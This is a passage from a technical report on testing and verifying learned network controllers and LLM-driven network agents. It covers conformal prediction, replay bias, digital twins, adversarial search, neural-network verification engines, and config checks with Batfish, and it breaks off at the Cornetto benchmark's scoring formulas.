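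*Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026) applies the method to two xApps, one that raises a base station's transmit power to improve radio coverage and one that lowers it to save energy. A simple model predicts the weakest signal that any phone in the cell will receive after both changes. Ten runs of a simulation with 13 base stations and 117 phones supplied 180 past errors. For 95% coverage, k is 181 × 0.95 = 171.95, which rounds up to 172, and the 172nd smallest error was 3.36 dB.

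The operator's limit in the simulation was −95 dBm. If the forecast is at least −91.64 dBm, the signal should stay above the limit even after an error of 3.36 dB, and the controller lets both orders through. If the forecast is below −98.36 dBm, the controller intervenes. Between those values, it holds back the power cut and waits for the next measurement, for at most two half-second cycles. In separate runs, the true value was within 3.36 dB of the forecast 94.7% of the time, close to the target.

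That figure supports the forecast, but it is much weaker evidence about the service. With the new controller, the signal was still below the operator's limit at 58.2% of decisions, compared with 78.5% when the coverage xApp always won and 92.8% with no intervention. The safety guarantee is also weaker than it sounds. It limits to 5% the share of all conflicts that the controller lets through and that then turn out badly. The controller let through only 4.8% of conflicts, so the limit would have held even if all of those had turned out badly. Wadud and colleagues observed no such case, which is better evidence of safety. They also measured the 94.7% with the new controller switched off. It may not hold with the controller on, because changing transmit power changes the data on which the controller's margin depends.

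Sample size also limits conformal prediction. With 180 past errors, the margin for 99% coverage is the largest error on record, and 99.9% coverage needs at least 999 past errors.

### Recorded traffic and the trouble with replay

Recorded traffic is the most realistic source of trials, and it works well for a component that only observes. An assessor can replay a month of logs through an intrusion detector and count its mistakes, because the detector's alarms would not have changed the traffic.

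A slice allocator's decisions would have changed what the log recorded. Suppose the log shows that the old allocator gave a slice 8 blocks and that the slice's queue then grew for a minute. The new allocator would have given the slice 14 blocks, which would have drained the queue. In the replay, the queue grows anyway, so the new allocator's later decisions respond to a backlog that it would have prevented. The error can also favour the new allocator. If it gives a slice too few blocks, the replay still shows the healthy queue that the old allocator produced.

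Readers can draw the wrong conclusion from a log even about a single decision. Qchohi, Moysen Cortes and Zecchin (2026), in *Confounding-Valid Conformal Inference for Counterfactual KPIs in Wireless Networks*, simulated a controller that schedules eight users either by round-robin, which serves them in turn, or by a method that takes account of their radio channels. The controller preferred round-robin when it had plenty of resource blocks, but the log did not record their number. Anyone reading that log would see short queues after round-robin and might credit the scheduler, when the cause was the supply of blocks.

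Qchohi and colleagues used conformal prediction on 7,000 logged decisions to forecast the queues that round-robin would leave, aiming for 90% coverage. Actual coverage was about 91% when the controller's choice did not depend on the missing variable, but fell to about 78% when it depended entirely on that variable. In a second simulation, which modelled handover, coverage fell to 75%.

The remedy is to take some decisions at random, which breaks the link between the choice and the hidden variable. Adding 50 randomised decisions brought average coverage back above 90%, but a single operator using a sample that small could still get lower coverage. When Qchohi and colleagues repeated the exercise for the channel-aware scheduler with 100 different data splits, coverage fell below 87.5% in between 23 and 30 of them, depending on how strongly the hidden variable influenced the controller. Random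 decisions also give some users worse service, so an operator would normally randomise only when either option is acceptable. Finally, 50 isolated decisions don't show how a new allocator would behave over an hour in which its earlier decisions affect the conditions it faces later.

### Simulators and digital twins

A simulator restores the missing feedback by computing how the queues respond to whatever the component does. It can also produce a full stadium or a failed neighbouring cell on demand. A network digital twin is a virtual copy of one network that the operator keeps up to date with data from the real one. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) lists synchronisation, data management and modelling among the open problems. It adds that a twin can predict an action's likely effects but cannot by itself determine whether the network should allow it.

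The assessor has to test a twin before relying on it. A reasonable start is to compare the twin's values for the quantities that the component reads, such as signal quality, demand and queue length, with real measurements from weeks that nobody used to tune the twin. *Principles and Methodologies for AI/ML Testing in Next Generation Networks* (Alavirad, Raghothaman and colleagues, 2024) includes an example comparison of real and simulated parameters. Failures tend to occur at the extremes, so the assessor should compare the busiest 1% of hours separately as well as comparing averages.

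The next check is to feed the twin the live controller's decisions and see whether its queues and violations follow the measured ones. This can still overstate the twin's accuracy, because all the data used to tune it came from a network under that same controller. A harder test is to record the twin's forecast for a change, make the change in a few live cells, and compare the forecast with the result. The twin can also be tested on past incidents. If it cannot reproduce last year's overload when given last year's traffic, it is poorly suited to finding future overloads.

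Fast simulation in a digital twin can make the evidence look stronger than it is. The live failure rate can be as high as the twin's failure rate plus the rate at which the twin and the live network disagree about whether a decision fails. For example, an assessor might run 299,572 trials in the twin without a failure, and compare the twin with the live network in 2,995 independent cases without finding a disagreement. The trials support a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 in the twin, but the comparisons only support a disagreement rate below 1 in 1,000. Together, they support only the claim that the live failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000.

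### Searching for bad cases

A deliberate search uses each test result to choose the next input. The search needs a score to maximise, and recent studies use the performance gap between the learned component and a better alternative under the same conditions. If the score were poor performance alone, the search would find broken links on which no method could do well.

*Blackbox Performance Analysis of LLM-based Network Control* (Alizadeh, Namyar and colleagues, 2026) searches for bad cases in traffic engineering, which divides the demands on a long-distance network among the available paths. The main target, LMTE, adds trained layers to a language model. The search tool, LENS, needs only LMTE's inputs and outputs. It starts from a valid set of demands, and a reinforcement-learning agent changes several at once. LENS then runs both LMTE and a conventional solver that computes the best possible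 routing, and uses the difference in delivered traffic as the agent's reward. From time to time, LENS identifies the demands that contribute most to this difference, holds them fixed and keeps changing the rest.

The same tool also examined Teal, a learned system without a language model. The gaps below are shares of the network's total link capacity:

| System | Accuracy on unseen test traffic | Largest gap with any valid traffic | Largest gap with restricted traffic |
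|---|---|---|---|
| LMTE | Above 99.5% | 57.51% | 15.4% |
| Teal | Above 99.5% | 64.70% | 9.4% |

For LMTE, the restriction kept each demand and the total demand no higher than the largest values in the training data. The restricted figures matter most to an operator, though the limits still allow combinations of demands that may never occur together. The search found how large the gap can be but gives no estimate of how often it would occur.

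Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026), in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, searched over sequences of conditions, which suits controllers whose actions affect what happens next. For the learned congestion controller Sage, their tool ReGuard varies a link's bandwidth, loss and delay from moment to moment. It runs Sage and three conventional controllers, BBR, Cubic and NewReno, on separate copies of the same emulated link. The search maximises

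gap = score of the best conventional controller − score of Sage

where the score combines delivery rate, delay and loss. On ordinary traces the average gap was 1.7%. On the conditions that ReGuard found it was 63.8%. In one case, a fast link with occasional packet loss, Sage treated the losses as congestion and achieved 94% less throughput than BBR. For the video component Pensieve, the gap on a logarithmic quality score grew from 1.09 to 4.84.

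These gaps are lower bounds, because a better reference than the best of three conventional controllers would widen them, and a longer search might too. Hè and colleagues prove a limit on how far their result can be from the true worst case, but that limit depends on how well the search and the reference performed, and neither is known exactly.

Conventional components also have bad cases. *CCLab* (2026) reports a search that found bandwidth patterns that reduced link utilisation by about 12% for Orca and 7% for Canopy, both learned congestion controllers. The conventional controllers in the same experiment lost more utilisation. A large drop is therefore a reason to examine the conditions that caused it, and the assessor should run the same search on the existing controller before concluding that the learned one is worse.

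### Why a search that finds nothing is weak evidence

When a search finds no failures, there may be none to find or the search may have missed them, and the result does not show which. The zero-failure rule cannot settle this because it requires trials drawn at random from service conditions, and search inputs are chosen deliberately.

Alizadeh and colleagues' comparisons show how much the gap found depends on the search method. They ran random search, hill climbing and simulated annealing on the same LMTE task, and under the restricted conditions LENS found a gap about 180% larger than the best of the three did. By that ratio, an assessor who used only those three methods would have reported a gap of about 5.5% instead of 15.4%. The comparison is clearest for a conventional routing rule, because another program can calculate its true worst gap. LENS eventually found that gap, while the best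 of the simple searches found less than a seventh of it in the same time.

Simple methods do not always do so badly. On Sage, random search was the strongest rival to ReGuard, whose gap was only 1.6 times as large. But nobody knows beforehand whether a simple method will come this close. In *CCLab*, bandwidth patterns designed to hurt one controller sometimes hurt a second controller more than the patterns designed for the second, so the targeted search had missed a worse case.

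An assessor can test a search method by planting faults for it to find. For the slice allocator, the assessor could add a rule that allocates no blocks when two chosen inputs each fall within a window covering 1% of their range. This fault occupies 1 part in 10,000 of the input space, so 10,000 uniformly random inputs have a 63% chance of hitting it. Adding a third input to the rule reduces the chance to 1%. If the search misses most of the planted faults, its failure to find real ones is weak evidence that none exist. Finding the planted faults strengthens that evidence, but only for faults of a similar kind, and ruling out every fault of a given kind requires an exhaustive proof. The test report should therefore give the search method, the number of inputs tried, the operating range and the share of planted faults found. It should also list the worst cases discovered so that the assessor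 can rerun them on the next version of the model.

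## Proving properties of the trained model

Formal verification can sometimes settle a question that a search leaves open, by proving that a property holds for every input in the operating range. The assessor needs the model file, but not the training data or any knowledge of the training method, because verification works on the finished weights. Such a proof is possible because a network like the slice allocator is one long formula, whose only non-linear step, called ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero.

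### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a toy allocator with one input, a slice's violation ratio x, which runs from 0 to 1. It has a main neuron, ReLU(x), and a threshold neuron, ReLU(x − 0.6). Its output is a number of blocks:

y = 10·ReLU(x) − 15·ReLU(x − 0.6)

Suppose the operator requires y to stay between 0 and 6, and requires that a higher violation ratio never lead to fewer blocks.

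The quickest check calculates lower and upper bounds for each part of the formula in turn. The main neuron lies between 0 and 1, so its term lies between 0 and 10. Since x − 0.6 lies between −0.6 and 0.4, the threshold neuron lies between 0 and 0.4, and its term between −6 and 0. Adding the two terms' ranges gives an output between −6 and 10. No input can produce a value outside these bounds, but they are too loose to show whether the first requirement holds. An output of 10, for example, is impossible because it would need x = 1 in the main term and x ≤ 0.6 in the threshold term.

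Splitting the input range at x = 0.6 makes the output bounds exact. Below 0.6 the threshold neuron is off, so y = 10x, which rises from 0 to 6. Above 0.6 both neurons are on, so y = 10x − 15(x − 0.6) = 9 − 5x, which falls from 6 to 4. The true range is therefore 0 to 6, and the toy model meets the first requirement. Without simplifying the formula to 9 − 5x, interval arithmetic on the upper part would add [6, 10] and [−6, 0] to get [0, 10], because it lets x differ between the two neurons.

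The toy model fails the second requirement. At x = 0.6 the slice gets 6 blocks, and at x = 1 it gets 4. Anyone can confirm this counterexample by running the model twice. The largest possible fall is 2 blocks, so the property holds with a tolerance of 2 blocks but fails with any smaller tolerance.

### Three families of solver

Even the simplest real allocator has far too many on-off patterns of neurons for an engine to check one by one. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that checking networks of this kind is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast on every case as networks grow. Practical engines depend on ruling out many patterns at once.

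Constraint solvers, such as Marabou, look for an input that satisfies a list of conditions. The assessor includes the opposite of the requirement in the list, so any solution is a counterexample, and the requirement is proved if no solution exists. To check the toy network's upper limit, the list contains 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, the formula for y, and y > 6. Marabou handles everything except the ReLUs as linear algebra and splits a ReLU into its two cases when necessary. When the threshold neuron is off, y = 10x and x is at most 0.6, so y cannot exceed 6. When it is on, y = 9 − 5x and x is at least 0.6, which gives the same limit. Neither case has a solution with y > 6, so the upper limit is proved.

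Mixed-integer programming represents each ReLU with a variable that can only be 0 or 1. Write b for the threshold neuron's output and δ for its switch. Four inequalities reproduce the ReLU exactly:

b ≥ 0, b ≥ x − 0.6, b ≤ 0.4δ, b ≤ x − 0.6 + 0.6(1 − δ)

If δ = 0, the constraints force b to be 0. If δ = 1, they force b to equal x − 0.6. A general-purpose optimiser such as Gurobi can then find the largest value of any linear quantity. For two copies of the toy network with inputs x₁ ≤ x₂, it can find that the maximum of y₁ − y₂ is 2, at x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 1. This tells the assessor whether the property fails and how large the worst case is. The main neuron needs no switch because x is never negative. Identifying such neurons beforehand shortens the calculation.

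Bound propagation replaces intervals with straight lines, which preserve the connection between neurons. The threshold neuron never falls below the line ⅔(x − 0.6), so

y ≤ 10x − 15 × ⅔(x − 0.6) = 10x − 10x + 6 = 6

It never rises above the line 0.4x, so y ≥ 10x − 6x = 4x, which is at least 0. Both limits follow without splitting the range. The lower line could have any slope from 0 to 1 instead of ⅔, but a slope of 0 would prove only that y ≤ 10. Alpha-Beta-CROWN searches for good slopes and, where the lines are still too loose, splits the problem into smaller parts and tries again. Each part takes little more computation than a pass through the network, so the method suits hardware that can process thousands of parts in parallel.

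### whiRL and the loop around the controller

In *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021) brought these engines to networking with whiRL, a tool that used Marabou to check Aurora, Pensieve and DeepRM. Among other failures, whiRL found that Aurora could lower its sending rate after a period of excellent network conditions. The tool examined a limited number of consecutive decisions, so it was good at finding violations but could prove a property only for runs that ended within a few steps.

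*Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes how whiRL 2.0, the successor to whiRL, uses k-induction. To prove that Aurora eventually raises its rate if conditions stay excellent, the tool searches for k consecutive steps, starting from any state, in which conditions are excellent and the rate never rises. If no such sequence exists, Aurora must raise its rate within any k consecutive steps of excellent conditions. This proof succeeded with k = 2 in a few seconds. Proving that Aurora eventually lowers its rate if conditions stay poor needed k = 5 and took about 4.5 hours. Each step adds another copy of the network to the query, and the Aurora model in these proofs had only 48 hidden neurons.

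The closed loop between controller and network limits what such proofs can establish. whiRL 2.0 requires consecutive inputs to agree on the measurements they share, but it does not model queues or competing traffic in detail and otherwise lets the network respond in many ways. Its proofs therefore cover real links, but a counterexample may describe behaviour that no real link would produce. The two proofs also assume that conditions stay excellent, or stay poor, throughout the run, so they do not cover a link that alternates between the two.

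Verification can still provide a useful guarantee when a property fails. Aurora sometimes cuts its rate in excellent conditions, so whiRL 2.0 ran a binary search over the output to find a limit that these cuts never exceed in one step. An operator who can tolerate a cut of that size may accept the controller despite the violation.

### diffRL: comparing two copies of one policy

Zangooei and colleagues built diffRL, a tool that checks symbolic properties. It gives the engine two copies of the same policy, and the second copy's input is the first copy's input plus a permitted change.

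Verification is difficult because the allocation with the highest score varies across the range. Existing engines perform much better when the highest-scoring output is specified in advance, so diffRL generates a separate query for every forbidden pair of highest-scoring allocations. For the 30-level allocator, with allocations from 0 to 29 and a tolerance of 16, one query checks for an input where 20 blocks scores highest in the first copy and 3 blocks scores highest in the second. There are 14 + 13 + … + 1 = 105 pairs in which the second allocation is at least 16 below the first. Robustness also forbids rises of that size, so it needs 210 queries.

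The property holds exactly when no query has a solution, so splitting it into queries loses no accuracy. Zangooei and colleagues gave each engine 600 seconds per query and recorded the outcome as safe, unsafe or unknown. If every query used its full time, running 105 of them one after another would take an engine 17.5 hours. A single unknown result leaves the property unproved, even if the other 104 queries are safe.

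| Controller | Models checked | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Pensieve (video streaming) | 27,142 and 103,174 parameters | Engines decided most queries over 60–80% of each input's range, and far fewer over the full range |
| CMARS (slice allocation) | Two or three hidden layers, 15 or 30 levels | Mixed-integer programming decided every query for the two-layer models but ran out of time on some for the three-layer models |
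| Aurora (congestion control) | Three hidden layers of 128 neurons | All engines proved all three properties over 70% of each range; over the full range, only mixed-integer programming reached a verdict, and it found a counterexample to each |

With nine inputs, Aurora's 70% coverage amounts to about 4% of the volume of possible inputs.

Model size strongly affected how many queries the engines could decide. They left about 45% fewer queries undecided for the smaller Pensieve model than for the larger one, although the two models earned nearly identical rewards in training. An operator who wants proofs therefore has good reason to ask for the smallest model that meets the performance target. Among the 15-level allocators, the three-layer model had substantially more violations and more undecided queries than the two-layer one, though both 30-level models mostly complied. All these networks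 are tiny by modern standards, and language models, with billions of parameters, are far too large for these methods.

The engines settled surprisingly few of the same queries. For about 60% of the decided queries on the larger Pensieve model, one of the two engines that could run it found an answer and the other timed out. For the smaller model the share was about 35%. Marabou could not analyse Pensieve because it does not support the way that network divides its inputs into groups. But on the three-layer, 15-level allocator, Marabou found up to 30% more violations than mixed-integer programming. A test house with only one engine will probably fail to decide many queries that another engine could settle.

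### What the counterexamples are worth

The most extreme counterexample came from the two-layer, 30-level allocator. In a nearly idle cell, changing the inputs by at most a thousandth of their range moved the allocation from 3 blocks to 29. Giving an idle slice 29 blocks wastes spectrum but may do little immediate harm. The 15-level allocator produced a more worrying case, in which a small change cut the allocation from 9 blocks to 1 even though queues were about half full, many devices were active and the slice had recently missed its service level. The score for 9 blocks fell from 0.705 to −0.018, so the two options were not nearly tied. An assessor should sort counterexamples by their likely effect on the slice's users before deciding which ones the supplier must fix.

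The supplier can add the counterexamples to the training data and train again, but the retrained model needs new proofs because further training can undo earlier ones, as it did at some of Pensieve's checkpoints. Training can also change how hard the model is to analyse. The share of undecided queries varied considerably between checkpoints, even with the same model layout and input range, and Zangooei and colleagues note that later, better-behaved versions can be harder to resolve. A retrained allocator may therefore lose its proof either because the property no longer holds or because the engine now runs out of time. The operator's contract should specify which of these outcomes blocks a release.

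Some properties can be built into the model instead. The toy allocator's output falls because the threshold neuron has a weight of −15. If every weight between the violation ratio and the output were positive, the output could not fall as the ratio rose, and an assessor could check this by reading the signs of the weights in the model file. This rule works for a network with a single output but not for one with 30 competing scores, because every score can rise while the winner changes from 20 blocks to 10.

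### Rounding errors and contradictory verdicts

In their diffRL results, Zangooei and colleagues report that Alpha-Beta-CROWN finished every query for the three-layer, 30-level allocator but found fewer violations than Marabou. If finishing means reaching a verdict, the two engines must have given opposite verdicts on at least one query. Running Marabou's counterexamples through the allocator would show which engine was wrong.

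Rounding is one possible cause of such contradictions. The mathematics behind a proof uses exact numbers, but computers round after each step, and the result can depend on the order of the steps. In the common 32-bit format, (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 gives 0, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217. Subtracting the large numbers first gives 1. Rounding errors in a small network are usually far smaller, but they can still change which of two nearly equal scores is higher.

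Jia and Rinard (2021) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that someone can exploit this gap deliberately. They searched for inputs that broke robustness claims a verifier had accepted, and they constructed networks that led a verifier to a wrong answer. An assessor who does not trust the supplier should take the second attack seriously. The usual defence is to prove a slightly stronger property than the operator needs, with a margin larger than the possible rounding error. For the allocator, that means counting a forbidden allocation as a possible winner even when its score is slightly below the highest. A counterexample needs no margin if the assessor reproduces it on the deployed version.

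### When the deployed code differs from the model file

A proof applies to the formula given to the engine. Suppliers often compress a model before deployment by storing its weights with fewer digits, which can invalidate the proof. In the toy example, a slice with a violation ratio of 0.6 or more always gets at least 4 blocks. If the deployed version can store only even weights, 15 becomes 16, and the output at x = 1 becomes 10 − 16 × 0.4 = 3.6, below the proven minimum of 4. The assessor should therefore verify the compressed version.

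The analysed model can differ from the deployed one by more than rounding. Aurora's original network uses the hyperbolic tangent, a smooth curve, whereas the allocator uses ReLU. Many verification engines cannot handle the hyperbolic tangent, so Zangooei and colleagues analysed a version of Aurora retrained with ReLUs, which performs comparably. Their proofs and counterexamples apply to that version, not the original controller. A supplier who offers a proof may have made a similar substitution, and two models that perform similarly can have different worst cases.

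A proof about the model alone does not cover the code around it. If an error in the scaling software maps a signal of 10 dB to the value meant for 20 dB, the allocator may satisfy every proved property and still misallocate blocks. Simple surrounding code, such as a minimum allocation, can be added to the query as extra equations. For the rest, the assessor can first confirm that the deployed model file is identical to the verified one by comparing cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints of a file's contents. The assessor can then check the path from measurement to decision by feeding the same recorded measurements to the live software and the verified model and comparing their allocations.

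### Training a controller to be provable

Verifying a model after training often turns up a counterexample but no obvious way to fix the model. *C3* (Yang, Saxena and colleagues, 2024), a framework later renamed *Canopy*, puts the verifier inside the training loop of a congestion controller. It builds on Orca, in which the conventional controller Cubic proposes a congestion window, the amount of data that may be in transit at once, and a neural network multiplies that window by a factor between a quarter and four.

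Yang and colleagues chose two kinds of property, performance and robustness. The performance property requires that the window not grow when recent queueing delays have all been in the top quarter of their scale, and not shrink when they have all been in the bottom quarter. The robustness property requires that the window change by at most 1% when the measured delay is off by up to 5%.

During training, the verifier propagates intervals of possible delays through the neural network and the formula for the window, then calculates the share of the output interval that satisfies the property. If the bounds on the change in the window run from −2 to 6 packets and the window must not shrink, the score is 6/8 = 0.75. This score rises gradually as the controller gets closer to provably satisfying the property, which gives the training algorithm more guidance than a pass or fail would. In the version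 that Yang and colleagues preferred, the score makes up a quarter of the reward and Orca's original reward makes up the rest.

Interval bounds are as loose here as in the toy allocator, so the verifier divides the range of delays into 5 parts in training and 50 in evaluation. Yang and colleagues tested C3 and Orca on 22 patterns of link capacity, 18 artificial and 4 from real-world recordings. They counted a decision as certified only if all 50 parts passed:

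| Property | Decisions certified for C3 | Comparison with Orca |
|---|---|---|
| Window must not grow when delays are long | 50–66% | 2.2 to 3.6 times Orca's share |
| Window must not shrink when delays are short | 62–71% | 1.8 to 6.5 times Orca's share |
| Small measurement errors must not change the window much | 44–70% | Below 5% for Orca |

These figures are a large improvement, but the controller's behaviour is still far from proved. Between a third and a half of decisions had no certificate for long delays. Some of those decisions may still have been safe, because loose bounds can fail to prove a true property. The certificates that were issued are also limited, since each covers a range of delays but fixes the other inputs at their observed values. A diffRL proof over the same inputs would be a much broader claim.

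With this training, C3's 95th-percentile delay was 7–38% lower than Orca's on links with small buffers and 29–78% lower on links with large ones. When delay measurements had random errors of up to 5%, Orca lost up to 18% of its link utilisation, while C3 lost at most 2%. But C3's utilisation was 7.5% lower than Orca's on highly variable links with large buffers, and its training ran at about a fifth of the speed.

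Yang and colleagues also tracked the verifier's score for provable behaviour while training Orca in the ordinary way. Orca's reward rose, but this score fell. Across the Pensieve checkpoints, by contrast, violations mostly became rarer. A supplier's rising reward curve is therefore no evidence either way about whether a property holds.

### Worst-case guarantees in electricity grids

Grid researchers have applied the same mathematics to a problem where the right answer is known. Grid operators repeatedly solve the optimal power flow problem, which is to find the generator outputs that meet demand at the lowest cost without overloading any line. A neural network trained to predict the solution from the demand at each point of the grid is much faster than a conventional solver, but one bad prediction could overload a line.

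Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, used mixed-integer programming to find a neural network's worst prediction over a whole range of demands. They calculated the largest violation of a generator or line limit, the greatest distance between the predicted and optimal settings, and the largest excess cost. They could calculate the last two because the optimum obeys known equations, which can be included in the same program as the neural network. Nobody has such equations for the slice allocator, so its assessor has to rely on comparisons such as monotonicity.

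On test grids with up to 300 nodes, the proved worst-case errors were up to ten times larger than the worst that conventional sampling found. This is strong evidence against using the worst sampled error as a safety margin. The largest errors occurred at the edges of the range of demands, and training on a wider range than the guarantee covers reduced them. The same precaution is worth trying with the slice allocator, by requiring the supplier to train it on heavier loads than the operating range includes.

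The guarantees depend on the simplifications in the equations. Venzke and colleagues used the direct-current approximation, which ignores power losses and differences in voltage between nodes. Acting on a prediction that meets every line limit under this approximation could still cause an overload in the real grid, so an operator would first need to check it with the full equations.

*Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis, 2021) examines networks that classify a power grid's state as safe or unsafe, for example by whether the grid would survive the loss of any one line. The method finds a region around a chosen state in which the classification cannot change, and was demonstrated on grids with up to 162 nodes. This proves that the classification is consistent within the region, but not that it is correct. If the network wrongly classifies the chosen state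 as safe, the region may consist largely of dangerous states that are also labelled safe. Checking for this requires conventional simulation of the chosen state and of some states near the region's edge.

### Replacing the network with a decision tree

A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of simple tests, such as whether the violation ratio is above 0.4. Engineers can read a small tree, and a program can check every branch. One option is therefore to train a tree to imitate the neural network, a process called distillation, and to verify the tree instead of the network.

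In the toy allocator, a tree that assigns 1 block when x is below 0.2, 3 blocks from 0.2 up to 0.4, and 5 blocks from 0.4 upwards is always within 1 block of the network. The tree satisfies the monotonicity property because it never reduces the allocation as violations increase, but the network it imitates does not satisfy it. A weaker claim does carry over to the network. If the two always agree to within e blocks, the network's largest fall in allocation is at most the tree's largest fall plus 2e, which here gives 0 + 2 = 2 blocks. But establishing e for every input requires a proof about the network, which the tree was meant to avoid.

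In practice, suppliers measure how often a tree agrees with the network it approximates on a sample of inputs, and the two can disagree often. *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2020) introduced Metis, a tool that turns learned network controllers into trees. Zangooei and colleagues cite a fidelity of 84% for it. With that level of agreement and one decision per second, the tree and the network would differ on nearly 14,000 decisions a day. Those decisions may well include the unusual states that most concern an assessor, because the typical traffic used to train a tree contains few of them.

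If the operator deploys the tree itself, fidelity no longer matters, because the proof applies to the component that makes the decisions. The tree then only has to perform well enough. Meng and colleagues reported almost no loss of performance from the conversion, so the disagreements apparently had little effect on their tests. Before paying for a large verification effort on a small component such as the slice allocator, an operator should ask the supplier to try this conversion. If the tree needs thousands of branches to match the network's performance, engineers won't be able to read it, although a program can still check it.

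### Properties that nobody wrote

A verification engine checks only the properties it is given. In *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning*, Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2023) used one without specifying the correct behaviour. They expected good policies to tend to agree with one another, because bad ones go wrong in different ways. They trained several models on the same task, changing only the random seed, and used an engine to find the largest disagreement between each pair over a chosen range of inputs. They then repeatedly discarded the models that disagreed most with the others.

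Amir and colleagues first tried this on a standard exercise in which a controller balances a pole on a moving cart. All 16 of their models did well on the short platform used in training. The method then compared the models over a platform about four times as long and kept three. In 20,000 trials in the new setting, 11 models performed poorly and 5 performed well, including the three the method had kept. The method also selected better models for Aurora's congestion control.

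An outside assessor can use this method only if the supplier provides several trained versions, which is a modest request for a model as small as the allocator. Agreement between the versions is weak evidence when they all share a flaw. If the reward never penalised delays to emergency calls, 16 allocators trained on it could neglect those calls in the same way, and the engine would find little disagreement. Comparing the allocator with the operator's existing rule-based method can expose such a flaw, because the rules do not come from the same reward. Engineers can examine the largest disagreements one by one and write the missing property wherever the learned allocator is wrong.

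## Checking language models and agents that run networks

The language models behind network agents are far too large for the kind of proof that works on the slice allocator. An assessor can get further by checking each change the agent proposes and limiting the damage a bad one could do.

### What agents do in live networks

The German operator Deutsche Telekom has run an agent system called RAN Guardian in its mobile network since November 2025, mainly to prepare for crowds. The company describes three agents. The first searches event directories and social media for upcoming public events and estimates their size and location. The second compares the expected traffic with the capacity of nearby antennas, watches the network during the event and recommends measures. The third carries these out by reallocating radio resources or changing the configuration, and documents what it did. The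 agents use Google's Gemini 2.5 model. According to Deutsche Telekom's *AI Agents*, the system can also switch off some frequency bands in quiet periods.

In its first month, RAN Guardian triggered more than 100 corrective actions at Christmas markets. Deutsche Telekom reports that for the 2026 carnival season, the system identified about 130 events with over 10,000 expected visitors each and checked the 611 mobile sites serving them. Five sites reached peak load, and the system adjusted them during the events. The company says managing a major event now takes about a minute instead of hours. These are the company's own figures, and they cover actions and time saved, but not how many actions helped or how the cells would have performed without them.

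In 2026 Deutsche Telekom began extending RAN Guardian to the Czech Republic and Croatia. It also announced MINDR, a system of agents that diagnoses and repairs faults across the radio, transport and core networks, with the first production releases planned for later in the year. *Deutsche Telekom scales OpenAI across its network* (De Looper, 2026) reports that the company's partnership with OpenAI has moved from pilot to production, including in network automation. Moving beyond the radio network increases the damage a mistake can do, because a bad radio setting usually affects a few cells, while a bad routing change in the transport or core network can cut off a region.

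### Why an agent needs different checks from a small controller

A verification engine can check one property of the allocator by working through 105 forbidden pairs of outputs, whereas a configuration edit of only 20 words, chosen from a vocabulary of 1,000, has 10⁶⁰ possible versions. Most are meaningless, but a great many are valid, and several may be correct answers to the same request. Comparing the agent's text with a reference answer would therefore reject good edits. It could also accept bad ones, because a small difference in the text can have a large effect. Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues (2026) built a set of broken networks for *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair*. The faults altered an average of 0.44% of the configuration lines but 6.8% of the network's forwarding properties, and in the worst case almost half of those properties.

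Tools also make agents harder to check because each action, such as reading a counter, editing a file or restarting a router, changes what the agent sees next. With random sampling, one request can therefore lead to many different series of actions. The inputs are just as hard to bound, since an assessor cannot limit a text input such as an event listing to a numeric range like 0 to 1. A listing with the wrong date could lead RAN Guardian to prepare for the wrong evening.

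The agent can affect the network only through specific commands, whatever it reads or writes. A conventional program can check those commands without information about the model that produced them. Unlike a test of the model, this check remains valid when the provider replaces the model.

### One configuration change, from request to decision

A network verifier is a program that uses routers' configuration files to work out where each router would send traffic, without touching the live network. Protogeros and colleagues use Batfish, an open-source verifier, to check four kinds of requirement: traffic from a router can reach a destination, cannot reach it, always passes through a named router on the way, or divides across a given number of paths.

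In an invented example, a cell-site router, A, sends traffic to a data centre behind router D. The data centre houses the subscriber database and the operator's management servers. A firewall on router F blocks cell-site traffic to the management servers. The network uses OSPF, a protocol that sends traffic along the path with the lowest total cost. The costs are 20 for A–F–D (10 + 10), 50 for A–F–E–D (10 + 20 + 20) and 80 for the direct backup link A–D.

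An engineer asks the agent to take load off the busy link between F and D. The agent proposes a change to one line on router A:

```
interface link-to-F
-  ip ospf cost 10
+  ip ospf cost 100
```

The verifier then does the following:

1. It applies the edit to a copy of the whole network's configuration.
2. It computes the new routes. The cheapest path through F now costs 110, so A switches to the direct link at 80.
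3. It follows the traffic to each destination and evaluates every requirement.
4. It reports which requirements have changed from true to false.

| | Before | Cost of A–F raised to 100 | Cost of F–D raised to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path from A to the data centre | A–F–D | A–D | A–F–E–D |
| A can reach the subscriber database | True | True | True |
| A's traffic to the database passes through F | True | False | True |
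| A cannot reach the management servers | True | False | True |

The operator's software refuses the edit because it would break two requirements. An engineer who reviewed only the changed line could easily have approved it, since the line does not mention the firewall. Given the list of failures, the agent proposes raising the cost of F–D to 50. With that change, the path through E has the lowest cost, every requirement holds, and A's traffic moves off the busy link. The software then applies exactly the edit that passed.

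*GraphCue for SDN Configuration Code Synthesis* (2025) describes a similar loop in which the verifier builds the target network in software containers, applies the configuration and checks interfaces, protocol sessions and reachability. The agent turns each reported failure into an instruction for its next attempt.

The operator has to supply the requirements. Protogeros and colleagues derive them automatically from a configuration they know to be correct. Deriving them from a live network's configuration would save work but turn its existing mistakes into requirements. Some changes are meant to alter where traffic goes, so before seeing the agent's proposal, the engineer should list the requirements that may change.

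### How often the models get it wrong

Protogeros and colleagues used this kind of check to measure nine language models. Their benchmark, Cornetto, contains 231 broken networks of between 20 and 754 nodes, each with up to eight simultaneous faults. The model receives the network layout, the configuration files and the requirements that fail, and has to return edits. Two scores describe the result:

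restored = fixed / (fixed + still failing + newly broken)

broken = newly broken / (fixed + still failing + newly broken)

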